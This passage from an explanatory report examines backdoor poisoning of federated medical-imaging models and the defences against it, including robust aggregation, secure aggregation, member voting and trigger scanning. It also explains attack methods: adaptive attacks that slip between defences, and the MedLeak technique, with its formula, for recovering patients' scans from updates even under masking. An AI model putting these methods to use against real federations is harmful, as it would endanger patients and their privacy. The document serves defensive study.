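On handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, Krum cut the patch's success rate to 0.2%, but an attack that used rare, genuine images as triggers succeeded 96.5% of the time despite Krum. The second result is more worrying for hospitals because a pacemaker, as a trigger, is more like these images than like a patch.

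Dao and colleagues also measured how well several defences identified the malicious participants. Against the patch on CIFAR-10, only 4.1% of the updates that FLAME flagged were malicious. Random flagging would have averaged at least 10%, because at least one of the ten updates in every round was malicious. The poisoned updates were apparently more typical than many honest ones, as in the seven-hospital example. Multi-Krum was right 83% of the time, but it was given the number of malicious updates to expect in each round, which a real coordinator would not know.

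The best detector also changed with the data. DeepSight, which analyses the submitted models before clustering them, caught 10.4% of malicious updates in the patch attack on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% on the handwritten characters. A consortium therefore can't assume a detector that works on photographs will work on X-rays.

In rounds without attackers, FLAME flagged 39.3% of updates, or about eight of every 20 honest hospitals. DeepSight flagged 25.6%, and BackdoorIndicator flagged 99.1%. These averages don't show whether the same hospitals were flagged every time. If they were, their patients' data would be almost absent from training.

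### Attackers who know the defence

BackFed's attackers do not know the coordinator's rule, but a hospital inside a consortium might. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a much stronger adaptive attacker, who knows the rule and its settings and sees every honest update before sending any malicious ones. The federation had 20 participants, as in the example, and trained on CIFAR-10.

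Fenaux and colleagues argue that attackers can exploit any defence that handles only large or only small deviations from honest updates. They define δ as the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one. Filters and size limits work when δ is above some value δ₁, because the malicious updates stand out. Brief further training on clean data (fine-tuning) works when δ is below another value, δ₂, because the backdoor is weak enough to erase. Using both defences leaves no gap if δ₂ is at least as large as δ₁; otherwise, an attacker can succeed with a δ between the two values.

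The next table shows the smallest number of malicious participants that broke each defence, then the result of adding fine-tuning. Median-of-means divides updates into random groups, averages each group, and takes the median of those averages. Multi-Metrics ranks updates by three measures of distance and keeps the best 30%, or six of 20.

| Defence | Alone | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Broken by 1 (90.5% success) | Broken by 4 (67.9%) |
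| Krum | Broken by 1 (97.3%) | Held against 8 (26.9%) |
| Median-of-means | Broken by 2 (99.8%) | Broken by 2 (84.7%) |
| FLAME | Broken by 2 (55.6%) | Held against 8 (13.7%) |
| Multi-Metrics | Broken by 4 (98.9%) | Held against 8 (35.5%) |

Fine-tuning alone also failed against a single attacker, whose attack succeeded 87.5% of the time. Three of the combinations remained effective against eight attackers among 20 participants, the most that Krum allows for. They also remained effective when the data were uneven and when the images were handwritten digits.

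Some of these defences held only by a lenient standard. Fenaux and colleagues count a defence as successful if the attack success rate stays below 50%, and across their tests the three combinations left rates of 12% to 38%. If the detector from the example federation missed 38% of collapsed lungs on marked X-rays, compared with its usual 10%, the backdoor would still be dangerous. Clean accuracy was also lower with the combinations, at 75% to 80% on CIFAR-10 with eight attackers, compared with 85% for an undefended model.

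The attacker in these experiments is stronger than any single hospital is likely to be, because it sees the other hospitals' updates beforehand, whereas H receives only the shared model after each round. Fenaux and colleagues chose this worst case deliberately, as cryptographers do, since a defence that survives it should also survive weaker attackers. But a defence that fails the test may still stop a less informed attacker. Krum is the clearest example. The attack here has a 97.3% success rate against it, compared with 5.1% for the ordinary patch in BackFed, so a consortium that uses Krum depends partly on the attacker having limited information.

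FLAME withstood one fully informed attacker among 20 in these experiments, but in BackFed the ordinary patch succeeded against it 84.2% of the time. The two sets of experiments differed in the number of participants, the share taking part in each round and the training settings, so neither result predicts how FLAME would perform in a hospital federation.

Fine-tuning also requires clean data. Fenaux and colleagues used 2,000 images, or 4% of their training set. The same share of the example federation's data would be 4,000 X-rays. The coordinator would have to be sure that none came from H, without knowing that H is the attacker. It would also need enough images from children and other small groups, because fine-tuning shifts the model towards the patients in the clean set.

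## What encrypted updates hide

Krum, FLAME and the other rules that compare updates work only if the coordinator can read each hospital's update. Hospitals have good reason not to allow this, because an update can reveal the scans used to compute it. *Toward a tipping point in federated learning in healthcare and life sciences* calls it a common misconception that federated learning protects privacy on its own.

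### Recovering scans from an update

*MedLeak* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed how a malicious coordinator could recover a hospital's training images. The coordinator adds two layers to the front of the shared model before sending it out. Each neuron in the first added layer measures an image's average brightness and responds only if it exceeds that neuron's threshold. The thresholds rise from one neuron to the next, so two neighbouring neurons respond to the same images, except those whose brightness lies between their thresholds.

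Training produces a gradient for each neuron, which is the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. If g_w(l) and g_b(l) are the gradients for neuron l's weights and for its threshold term, and exactly one image x lies between thresholds l and l+1, then

x = (g_w(l+1) − g_w(l)) / (g_b(l+1) − g_b(l))

The subtraction cancels every other image, and the division leaves the pixel values of x. If several images lie between the same two thresholds, the result is a mixture of them, so the coordinator needs at least as many neurons as images to recover them all.

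In a simulation with five hospitals, the attack recovered 95.1% of chest X-rays and 96.2% of brain MRI scans from batches of 100. With batches of 500, it recovered 81.0% of the X-rays and 79.6% of the MRI scans in less than ten seconds. The images measured 224 by 224 pixels, and Shi and colleagues found the recovered images visually indistinguishable from the originals.

### Masks that cancel out

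Secure aggregation lets the coordinator add up the updates without reading them. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 4, 5 and 12. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 7, A and C on 3, and B and C on 2.

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | + 7 − 3 | 8 |
| B | 5 | − 7 + 2 | 0 |
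| C | 12 | + 3 − 2 | 13 |
| Sum | 21 | 0 | 21 |

The coordinator gets the correct sum, but can no longer tell that C sent the outlier. A rule that discards the number furthest from the median would remove C's update if the updates were unmasked, but removes B's when they are masked. In practice, masks are random numbers from a very large range, with a separate one for every parameter, so a masked update on its own reveals nothing about the original.

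Federated averaging needs only the sum of the hospitals' updates, so it works as before. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum, FLAME and FLTrust need the individual updates, so they no longer work as before. Fine-tuning the shared model on clean data is still possible because it doesn't use individual updates.

The masks do not stop MedLeak, which Shi and colleagues tested with secure aggregation in place. The coordinator sends the target hospital the layers described above, and sends every other hospital a version with thresholds higher than any image's brightness. The first extra layer never responds at those other hospitals, so they add zero to its part of the sum, leaving only the target's gradient. Increasing the number of hospitals from five to 25 made no difference.

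Shi and colleagues suggest that hospitals check the model they receive, but warn that tampering is hard to recognise in the first rounds, when the parameters are still random. Twenty hospitals could compare digital fingerprints of their copies to find out in any round whether they had received different versions. If the coordinator sent the same leaking version to everyone, the fingerprints would match, and the hospitals would have to find the extra layers by inspecting the model.

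### Two defences that never ran together

*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* tested secure aggregation against a coordinator that reads the updates but does not tamper with the model. Four centres with a total of 79 patients trained a network to turn brain MRI scans into synthetic CT scans for planning radiotherapy. The coordinator then tried to work out whether a centre had trained on a particular patient's scans, an attack called membership inference.

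With access to individual updates, the attack had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, depending on the centre. Secure aggregation reduced this to between 0.23 and 0.56 and barely affected image quality. The study describes the reduced scores as near random, which is true of three centres. An AUC of 0.23 is not near random, because reversing the attack's ranking would give 0.77.

To defend against poisoning, the study replaced averaging with the median. When the largest centre trained on pure noise, the average error at the other sites exceeded 740 Hounsfield units (the scale of CT brightness), compared with 87 to 119 without poisoning. The median reduced it to between 85 and 131. When the poisoned scans contained only 10% noise, the median was not consistently better than averaging. These attacks were sabotage, so the results do not show whether the median would protect against a backdoor.

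The study describes secure aggregation and the median as complementary, but reports no experiment that combined them. The coordinator cannot compute the median of masked updates, so a consortium that wants both privacy and a robust rule needs an additional method.

### Proving that an update is small

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a hidden number is true without revealing the number. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) added such proofs to secure aggregation. Each participant sends a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its update without disclosing it, and proves that the update is within a size limit. The coordinator can then enforce the limit on updates it cannot read.

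For a model with about 262,000 parameters, each participant had to send 75 MB, 72 times the size of the unprotected update, and the server needed about 20 seconds per participant. The image-translation network has 26.8 million parameters. If data size and server time grow in proportion, each hospital would send about 7.7 GB per round, and a single server would need about 11 hours per round for 20 hospitals. That is slow but may be feasible for a consortium, which could use several servers.

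Lycklama and colleagues also tested how much limiting the size of updates helps. Their attacker controlled one participant in every round, with a weight of 2.5% in the photograph classification task and 3.3% in the digit recognition task. Without a tight limit, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 80% on photographs and above 95% on digits. A suitable limit prevented the backdoor with hardly any loss of accuracy.

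Those backdoors targeted fairly common images, such as any handwritten 7. Size limits were much less effective when the target was rare, because few honest participants had examples to counteract the attack. One such target was a 7 written in the European style, which is still more common than Hospital H's mark.

A proof of size is also no evidence that the training images were correctly labelled. H can train on its 250 falsely labelled X-rays, get an update of normal size, and truthfully prove that the update is within the limit. Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in the definition of security in *Armadillo*. Their protocol guarantees that malicious participants can affect the sum only by misreporting their inputs within a permitted range, and a poisoned update of normal size is in that range.

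*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) mentions stronger proofs, which show that a participant carried out a training step correctly. These would stop an intruder from editing the update by hand, but correct training on false labels still produces a backdoor.

Armadillo lets hospitals hide their updates from the coordinator, but they must still trust it to follow the protocol. The privacy proof therefore does not cover a coordinator that sends out doctored models, as in MedLeak. Ma and colleagues also chose their test settings for federations with at most 5% corrupt participants, which is one hospital in a federation of 20.

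### Computing a robust rule in secret

Secure multiparty computation allows several computers to calculate a result from data that none of them can read. Each hospital splits its update into random-looking shares and sends one to each computer. The computers work on the shares and reveal only the final answer. In principle, they could run any aggregation rule this way, including Krum.

*SLVR* (2025) uses this approach for two checks. It rejects updates longer than a set multiple of the median length. It also tests each participant's model on other members' validation data, without disclosing the model or the data, and compares its accuracy with that of the previous shared model. H's model would probably pass because it reads unmarked X-rays correctly and the other members have no marked ones. The children's hospital's model might do worse if most of the validation images came from adults.

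*EIFFeL* (2021) lets the coordinator apply any public test that examines one update at a time, while learning only the sum of the updates. Because the test is public, honest participants can check in advance that their updates will pass. The compromised hospital can also run the test in advance and adjust its update until it passes.

Lycklama and colleagues consider general-purpose secure computation too demanding to be practical, but they were considering federations of many thousands of phones. According to Ma and colleagues, the work EIFFeL requires of each participant grows with the square of the number of participants. For the same model, replacing 1,000 phones with 20 hospitals would cut each participant's work by a factor of about 2,500.

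Trust may be the harder problem, because the computers that hold the shares can reconstruct the updates if they collude. Lycklama and colleagues doubt that organisations can easily set up independent servers, but a hospital consortium already has independent members who could run them. One of those members could be H, so the consortium would need a protocol that tolerates a dishonest computer.

Hospitals may also want evidence that the coordinator applied the agreed rule. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has participants commit to their updates so that the coordinator can prove it ran a similarity filter correctly, without revealing the updates or which ones it rejected. Keeping rejections secret protects honest hospitals with unusual patients, but the consortium cannot investigate H if it never learns that the filter rejected H's update.

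### Adding updates in small groups

A less demanding compromise is to apply the masks within small groups. The coordinator sees the sum of each group's updates, so it can compare the groups but not the hospitals in them. *CQSA* (2026) proposes a version that relies on quantum technology, but ordinary masks would also work.

Suppose the consortium arranges its 20 hospitals in a grid of four rows and five columns. In one round, the coordinator receives the sum of the updates from each row, and in the next, the sum from each column. If one row and one column both look unusual, the hospital where they cross is the likely cause.

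This works only if the hospital is unusual in both rounds and still stands out after the coordinator adds its update to three or four others. The children's hospital is more likely to meet both conditions than H is. Discarding a suspicious row would also throw away the training that four honest hospitals did for that round.

Small groups add almost no computation, but they weaken privacy. To work out one hospital's update, the coordinator would need the help of the other 19 hospitals in a group of 20, but only the other three in a group of four. Repeatedly changing the groups also lets the coordinator estimate what is persistently different about each hospital, which is the kind of information the masks are meant to hide.

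### Inspecting updates inside protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, often called an enclave, that even the computer's owner cannot read. Hospitals would encrypt their updates so that only the enclave could decrypt them. The program inside would run FLAME or another rule and release only the combined update. Before sending anything, each hospital could check which program the enclave is running by verifying a statement signed by the chip.

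The statement shows which program ran, but not whether that program can detect a backdoor. The rule inside the enclave gives the same wrong results as it would on a coordinator's ordinary server. An enclave at H could similarly show that H used the prescribed training software, which would block model replacement but not false labels.

Protected hardware avoids the heavy cryptography of the other methods, so it can usually handle larger models and more complicated rules, but hospitals must trust the chip's manufacturer and the people who wrote the program. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips by measuring side effects of the computation, such as its timing, so a determined coordinator with physical access to the machine remains a risk.

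### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one contributor from the finished model. The same limit restricts how much one contributor can change the model, so it also works against backdoors. The usual method is to clip every update to a maximum size C and add random noise to the sum. The noise may drown out the small parameter changes that make up a backdoor.

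In the version that protects whole hospitals, the guarantee for any set S of possible models is

P(model in S, with H) ≤ e^ε · P(model in S, without H) + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Let S be the set of models that miss collapsed lungs on marked X-rays, and suppose training without H has a 1% chance of producing such a model. Ignoring δ, an ε of 1 limits the chance with H to 2.7%. An ε of 5 gives a limit of 148%, which allows any probability.

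Many medical applications of differential privacy protect individual patients instead of hospitals. The combined ε for H's 250 poisoned images is then 250 times the ε for one image. Even a strict ε of 0.1 per image becomes 25, which gives no useful protection against the backdoor.

Protecting whole hospitals takes a lot of noise when there are only 20 of them. Suppose each hospital's update is clipped to a length of at most C, and the coordinator adds noise with a standard deviation of C to each of the 262,000 parameters in the sum. After division by 20, the noise has a total length of about 26C, while the average update can't be longer than C. With 5,000 phones, the noise would be only about 0.1C. Noise partly cancels from round to round, but after 50 rounds it would still reach about 180C, compared with at most 50C for the sum of the average updates. Even with this much noise, standard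 calculations put the privacy loss, ε, in the tens.

A consortium of this size could therefore tolerate only a smaller amount of noise, which would provide no meaningful guarantee. FLAME already adds some noise, and it still failed to stop the ordinary patch in BackFed.

Noise would reduce accuracy more for some patients than for others. Lycklama and colleagues point out that models must memorise rare cases to handle them well, and that backdoors exploit this ability. Noise strong enough to stop a model from memorising H's mark could also stop it from learning what an infant's thymus looks like. The image-translation study did not test differential privacy, partly because radiotherapy planners calculate doses from the brightness of each point in the synthetic CT.

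*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) argues for combining privacy and robustness methods in hospitals. Under secure aggregation, differential privacy needs a robustness method because the coordinator can't clip updates it can't read. Each hospital has to clip its own update, and H could skip that step unless it had to prove its update's size.

### Whether privacy law protects the attacker

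Abtahi and colleagues argue that HIPAA and GDPR create blind spots that poisoners can exploit, because institutions avoid comparing data across patients and sites. In their most detailed example, which doesn't involve federated learning, 200 to 500 people book appointments and recite scripted symptoms so that AI note-taking software fills the health records with false histories. Uncovering that scheme would mean comparing the visits of identifiable patients, which is a much greater intrusion than comparing 20 hospitals' updates.

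Abtahi and colleagues also concede much of the legal point. They cite provisions in GDPR and HIPAA that permit data processing for healthcare operations and legitimate security interests, and they describe the difficulties as operational hurdles, not insurmountable barriers. One of these provisions, GDPR Article 9(2)(i), covers the quality and safety of healthcare and medical devices, where EU or national law provides a basis. HIPAA's Security Rule goes further and requires hospitals to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data and to protect those data from improper alteration.

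These laws may apply to updates. *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Genomic Research* (2024) notes that GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but MedLeak shows that scans can be recovered from an update. The coordinator would need a legal basis for inspecting updates, and contracts that limit what it may do with them.

Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026), in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same laws. They argue that healthcare systems governed by HIPAA and GDPR must be able to fully trace updates, participants' behaviour and the results of defences. They make this argument to justify their own logging system, not as legal analysis, but it fits the Security Rule better than the idea that the law requires hiding updates from the coordinator.

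Neither law requires secure aggregation by name. A consortium that hides every update from its coordinator has chosen to guard against a dishonest coordinator, which makes a dishonest hospital harder to detect. Privacy law is a more serious obstacle to examining H's scans. Confirming that 250 X-rays carry a mark and a false label requires someone to look at them, and they are patient records that H controls.

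## Checks among the member hospitals

A coordinator usually has few scans of its own, while the member hospitals have thousands. FLTrust uses a small trusted dataset held by the coordinator, but members can also test models on their own patients' scans. If they test only the combined model, secure aggregation can stay in place because nobody needs to read an individual update.

### Voting on the shared model

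*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) proposed that members vote on every new model. After averaging the updates, the coordinator sends the result to n members, along with the models accepted in recent rounds. Each member runs all of them on its own images and votes to accept or reject the new one. If at least q vote to reject, the coordinator discards the round and returns to the previous model.

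Members base their votes on the kinds of mistakes the models make. For each class, a member calculates the share of its images that the model wrongly leaves out of that class and the share it wrongly puts in. It then measures how much each share changed from one model to the next, which gives 20 numbers for a ten-class task. A statistic called the local outlier factor measures how isolated the newest set of numbers is from earlier sets. The member votes to reject if the factor is higher than its recent average.

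Members have much less to compare when the model is a pneumothorax detector. It has only two classes, so every missed pneumothorax is also a wrong "no pneumothorax", and the only error figures are missed cases and false alarms.

The threshold q has to be higher than the number of malicious members, or they could block every clean model, but low enough for the honest members who notice an attack to reach it. When Andreina and colleagues tested attackers who knew the defence, half of the voters misjudged a poisoned model in the worst case. If half of the 19 honest hospitals in the example federation overlooked the backdoor, nine or ten would still vote to reject. That would be enough to stop the model with a threshold of nine, but not with a simple majority of 11.

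In the main tests, ten members voted on each model after comparing it with about 20 earlier ones, and five votes were enough to reject it. On CIFAR-10 photographs, they caught every poisoned model and rejected 2.1% to 2.9% of clean ones. When the server also voted, the share of clean models rejected rose to at most 4.3%. At these rates, a consortium would lose one or two clean rounds in 50. A server working alone, with its own small dataset, rejected 11% to 19% of clean models.

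The perfect detection rate is less certain than it looks because each setting involved at most three poisoned updates in each of five runs. Even with no misses in 15 attempts, the true miss rate could be as high as 18%. Detection also depended on the number of earlier models. With 30 instead of 20, the voters missed 20% to 60% of attacks on the photographs, and with ten they missed every attack on a set of handwritten characters. Andreina and colleagues chose 20 after seeing these results.

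With 20 earlier models, the voters made no errors on the handwritten characters. But the attack in that test mislabelled an entire class of character, so any member with ordinary examples of the class could notice it. The result is therefore weak evidence that members would detect a hidden trigger.

### Why clean scans may miss the trigger

The voters in the BaFFLe experiments had no images containing the trigger. They detected the attacks because planting the backdoor also changed the model's mistakes on ordinary images. The attacker used model replacement, whereas Hospital H's data poisoning is more gradual. Each slightly altered model would join the history that members use to judge the next one, so a slow attack could look like normal training progress.

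A hospital with a small test set can also miss a backdoor's small side effects. Suppose a hospital sets aside 500 X-rays, 50 of which show a collapsed lung, and the detector finds 45. One more missed case would lower sensitivity from 90% to 88%, so the hospital could not measure any smaller change. If the backdoor changed no answers on unmarked X-rays, all 19 honest hospitals would vote to accept the model.

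In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) make the same objection to BaFFLe. In their test, it failed to stop an attacker who had trained the malicious update to resemble honest ones, and the backdoor succeeded 80% of the time. Attackers who knew the defence did worse in the original BaFFLe tests, where the voters missed 11% of their attacks under one division of the data and none under the other two. Those attackers could check their updates only against their own images, and could not predict how the model would behave on other members' data.

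BaFFLe also does not identify the attacker. If H poisoned every round and the members noticed each time, the coordinator would discard every round and training would stop.

### Examining one another's models

CrowdGuard has member hospitals inspect each hospital's model before the coordinator combines the models. A hospital's model can reveal its patients' scans, so the inspection takes place inside protected hardware, called enclaves. Each hospital encrypts its trained model and sends it to an enclave on the coordinator's server. That enclave passes the models to enclaves at the member hospitals, and these enclaves run the models on local images and return votes.

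The test looks inside the network instead of relying on its final answers. Rieger and colleagues argue that a backdoor can leave the diagnosis of an ordinary scan unchanged, but must still alter how some of the network's neurons respond. For each layer, the enclave measures how far a hospital's model has moved the neurons' outputs from those of the previous shared model. It divides this distance by the same distance for the inspecting hospital's own model. If r is the resulting ratio, the score is

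sign(r − 1)·(r − 1)²

A model that moved the outputs 1.2 times as far scores 0.04, and one that moved them three times as far scores 4. The squaring makes large differences stand out. The enclave calculates these scores separately for each class and for two measures of distance, then reduces each set to one number per model. If statistical tests find a suspicious pattern, the enclave splits the models into two groups and marks the smaller group as poisoned. It repeats this with the remaining models until the tests find no more suspicious patterns.

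Each hospital compiles a list of votes on the others' models. The coordinator's enclave sorts the lists into two groups by similarity, discards the smaller group, and adopts the most common list in the larger one. This method requires more than half of the members to be honest. It is less fragile than counting the votes on each model separately, because with nine attackers among 20 hospitals, one mistaken vote by an honest hospital could leave a separate count tied at ten each.

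Protected hardware cannot guarantee an honest vote, because a compromised hospital could give it false images. The system relies on the other hospitals to outvote the compromised one.

Rieger and colleagues report that CrowdGuard caught every poisoned model and wrongly rejected none in nearly all their tests. These included federations of 20 with one to nine attackers, and data in which each participant held images of a different class. The second of these is encouraging for the children's hospital, because an honest member with unusual data did not necessarily look malicious. The exception was the first round from a randomly initialised model. According to the paper's text, CrowdGuard accepted every model in that round, but the results table implies that it rejected every one. The backdoor did not take hold in either account.

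The tests used CIFAR-10 photographs and handwritten digits, not medical images. The attackers poisoned between 10% and 90% of their data, whereas H poisons 5%, so H's model may differ less from an honest one than any poisoned model in the tests did. Inspecting 20 models in protected hardware took 29.5 seconds, but it would take longer with X-ray networks and images.

### Training again without one hospital

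The consortium can also test a hospital's influence by leaving it out. It trains the detector once with all 20 hospitals and again without that hospital, then compares the two models' answers on the same X-rays. Repeating this for every hospital produces 20 lists of disagreements, one for each hospital.

This works well for a trigger that occurs naturally. In the earlier pacemaker example, the backdoored detector and one trained without H would disagree on about 34 of the 40 test X-rays that show a collapsed lung in a patient with a pacemaker. An invented mark would produce no such disagreements because the test set has no marked X-rays.

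H's own training data contains 250 poisoned X-rays that carry the mark. On these images, a detector trained without H would find about 225 collapsed lungs, while the backdoored one would find only 12 or 13. An outside radiologist could examine the more than 200 images on which the two models disagree. But this check works only on the images that H actually used, and an intruder on the training computer could hand over clean copies instead.

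Models from two training runs with the same members would also classify some X-rays differently, because training involves random choices. If they differed on 3% of the 1,000 collapsed lungs in the test set, that would be about 30 cases, almost as many as the backdoor affects. But only about one of those would be in a patient with a pacemaker. A concentration of differences in one kind of patient is therefore more informative than the total number.

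Even that does not prove an attack. If leaving out the children's hospital lowered sensitivity for children as much as in the earlier example, the models would disagree on about ten of the 50 collapsed lungs in children, all in one group of patients. Radiologists can often tell such a case from an attack by reading the disputed scans. If the model trained with the hospital is usually right, the hospital probably contributed useful knowledge of rare patients. The hospital's data did harm if the model trained without it is right, but the cause could be honest labelling errors rather than an attack.

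Leaving out each of 20 hospitals in turn would take 20 extra training runs, or 40 days of computing if each run took two days. The consortium could instead leave out groups of four, which takes five runs, and then test the four hospitals in the suspicious group one at a time. That makes nine runs, or 18 days, though leaving out four hospitals at once also removes more of the rare cases. Starting from a saved model halfway through training would be faster still, but could carry over a backdoor that H had already planted.

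With a million phones, the same method would take a million extra runs. Each phone would also have so little influence that leaving it out would make no measurable difference.

Leaving out one hospital may not remove a backdoor that two hospitals planted. Omitting a hospital can also undermine secure aggregation. If the runs with and without that hospital start from the same model, and the other hospitals send the same first-round updates in both, the coordinator can subtract one sum from the other and recover the omitted hospital's update. Starting each run from different parameters would prevent this.

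### Checking the data at each hospital

Hospitals can also check images and labels before training. Mirsky and colleagues recommend creating signed image records at the scanner. These records would expose added marks but not false labels.

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and altering even one pixel of an image changes it. Each hospital could give the coordinator hashes of its images and labels before the first round, so that an auditor could later confirm that the hospital was presenting the same files. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, recommend recording the versions of the code and data behind each model, with hashes as one way to identify them. They propose this for reproducibility and for tracing changes in performance, but the same records would also make it harder for H to swap in clean images before an audit.

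If H poisons its data before recording the hashes, the poisoned files will match them, so the hashes will not reveal the tampering. Hashes also do not show that H trained on the recorded files, unless approved training code inside protected hardware checks each image's hash as it loads the image. The table shows what each measure could reveal or prevent.

| Check | Marks added to X-rays | False labels | Update edited by hand |
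|---|---|---|---|
| Signed image records | Yes, if added after signing | No | No |
| Hashes fixed before training | Only later changes | Only later changes | No |
| Re-reading a random sample | If the reader notices the mark | If the reader sees the disease | No |
| Approved code in protected hardware | No | No | Yes |

Re-reading is the only one of these checks that compares a label with what the X-ray shows. H poisoned 250 of its 5,000 images, or 5%, so a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned image (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The coordinator should draw the sample after H has fixed its hashes, so that H cannot choose which images the reader sees. The reader should assess each X-ray without seeing its label.

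Reviewing a sample of images exposes a poisoned one only if the reader recognises that something is wrong. In H's case, an X-ray labelled "no pneumothorax" shows a collapsed lung, which a radiologist can often see. If the attacker had used a backdoor that leaves the labels plausible, the reader would have to notice the mark itself.

Honest labeling mistakes make H harder to identify. Suppose 2% of the other labels are wrong at every hospital and the reader makes no errors. A sample of 60 would contain an average of 1.2 wrong labels at an honest hospital and 4.1 at H. If the consortium investigated any hospital with four or more, it would catch H only about 60% of the time and would have a 46% chance of investigating at least one of the 19 honest hospitals. A larger sample would better distinguish H from the honest hospitals but would take more of the radiologists' time.

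The audit is much weaker against the pacemaker attack, in which H relabels only 20 images. A sample of 60 X-rays would have about a 21% chance of including at least one of them, and the reader would need to check about 700 to raise that chance to 95%.

A simpler check might catch the original attack without a reader. H began with 500 X-rays showing a collapsed lung and relabelled half of them, so the share of its images labelled with that diagnosis fell from 10% to 5%. Ellrott and colleagues recommend that sites share summary statistics about their data, which could expose this drop. Hospitals differ in how many such patients they see, so it is better to compare H's labels with its own radiology reports than with other hospitals' labels. If 500 reports mention a collapsed lung but only 250 images are labelled with one, H has to explain the difference. An attacker could avoid this by changing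 the reports as well, or by adding poisoned copies of images and leaving the originals unchanged.

### What real consortia document

FeTS used OpenFL, a framework developed by Intel, to train a model across 71 sites that outlines brain tumours. EXAM used NVIDIA software and data from 20 institutions to predict how much oxygen patients with COVID-19 would need. Both systems let a central server identify each site by a digital certificate and receive its update. The published results of both projects concentrate on how well the models performed and give much less detail on how the organisers chose members, who could expel one, or how long anyone kept the logs.

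Rieger and colleagues give FeTS as an example of a federation CrowdGuard could protect, and they were adding their code to OpenFL. That would make the defence available to hospitals, but it is not evidence that FeTS ever used it.

A more recent example comes from Apheris, a company that runs federated networks for medical research. In October 2026, Deutsche Telekom announced in *Souveräne Vernetzung für die medizinische Forschung* that Apheris's customers could run their networks on cloud servers from its subsidiary T-Systems. Apheris says one existing network connects several hospitals and covers health records and images from more than 50,000 patients. The announcement also cites a 2025 feasibility study that used 512 MRI cases from three institutions to outline multiple sclerosis lesions. The companies' own claims concern privacy and capacity, not resistance to a malicious member.

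The table compares the general advice from Ellrott and colleagues with what the FeTS and EXAM software provides and what Deutsche Telekom describes.

| Question | Recommended practice | FeTS and EXAM software | Apheris and T-Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Written procedure for adding a site | Left to the organisers | Not described |
| Authentication | Secure login and access rules | Digital certificate for each site | Not described |
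| Control of code | Record the version used in training | Common software at every site | Training runs at each hospital; who approves the code is not described |
| Visibility of updates | Assess what they could reveal | Server receives each site's update | Apheris combines the parameters in T-Systems' cloud; whether it can read each one is not described |
| Logs | Audit trails and regular review | Available, but organisers decide how long to keep them | Not described |
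| Exclusion | Written procedure for removing a site | Operator can refuse a site's connection | Not described |

A consortium that is technically able to disconnect a site may still lack the authority to do so. Ellrott and colleagues recommend a written agreement that covers how a member can leave and what obligations continue afterwards. They also call for a plan for responding to poisoning, including how to return to an earlier model, but give no example of a consortium that has adopted such a plan.

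Their advice on detecting an attack is less useful against H. They suggest monitoring overall performance and tracing changes to the sites that supplied the data. This could reveal sabotage or a mislabelled dataset, but H's backdoor barely changes overall performance. They also recommend measuring performance separately for each site and patient group, and pausing training if the gaps become too large, which could help in both the children's hospital and pacemaker examples.

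## Testing the finished model and limiting one hospital's influence

A consortium can also search the finished model for a backdoor. Every member has a copy of the model's parameters, so the search doesn't require reading a hospital's update or opening its archive. The search is difficult because the consortium doesn't know what the trigger looks like. The consortium can also train the model in a way that limits how far one hospital can change a diagnosis. In some cases, it can prove that limit mathematically without finding the backdoor.

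### Reconstructing the trigger

A small mark on an image is enough to change a backdoored model's diagnosis, whereas an ordinary model usually needs a larger change. Neural Cleanse, a widely used scanning method, uses this difference to detect backdoors. For each possible label, it computes the smallest patch that makes the model assign that label to images from all the other classes, then checks whether one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest.

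The patch consists of a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the patch covers (from 0 to 1), and a pattern p, which holds the new pixel values. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

For each label y, the search adjusts m and p to minimise

(error when the model should answer y for x′) + λ·‖m‖₁

Here ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels covered, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches.

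Neural Cleanse then uses the median absolute deviation to find outliers, as *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains. Suppose a model distinguishes seven diagnoses, and the smallest patches for them cover 60, 900, 950, 1,000, 1,050, 1,100 and 1,200 pixels. The median is 1,000, and the median distance from it is 100. The standard version multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. The 60-pixel patch is 940 pixels from the median, so it scores 6.3, well above the usual cut-off of 2. No other patch scores more than 1.4.

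This comparison can't work for the pneumothorax detector, which has only two labels. Two patch sizes are always equally far from their median, so both score 0.67 even if one is a hundred times the size of the other. The consortium would need something else to compare the sizes with, such as patch sizes from detectors it had trained itself on public X-rays.

Neural Cleanse can also miss some triggers. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that this kind of search assumes a trigger that works on images from any class. In the model with seven diagnoses, a mark that hid only collapsed lungs would violate this assumption. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) adds that such searches cannot find semantic or physical triggers, such as a pacemaker. The search would probably also miss a faint pattern or frequency change spread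 over the whole scan, because it favours small masks.

The search can also flag a model that has no backdoor. A collapsed lung sometimes shows only as a thin line near the top of the chest, and a modest patch there could hide it even from a clean model. If the search does find a real backdoor, the reconstructed patch may still differ from the attacker's mark. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) warns that retraining the model to ignore the wrong patch is much less effective at removing the backdoor.

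### Activations, pruning and mixed images

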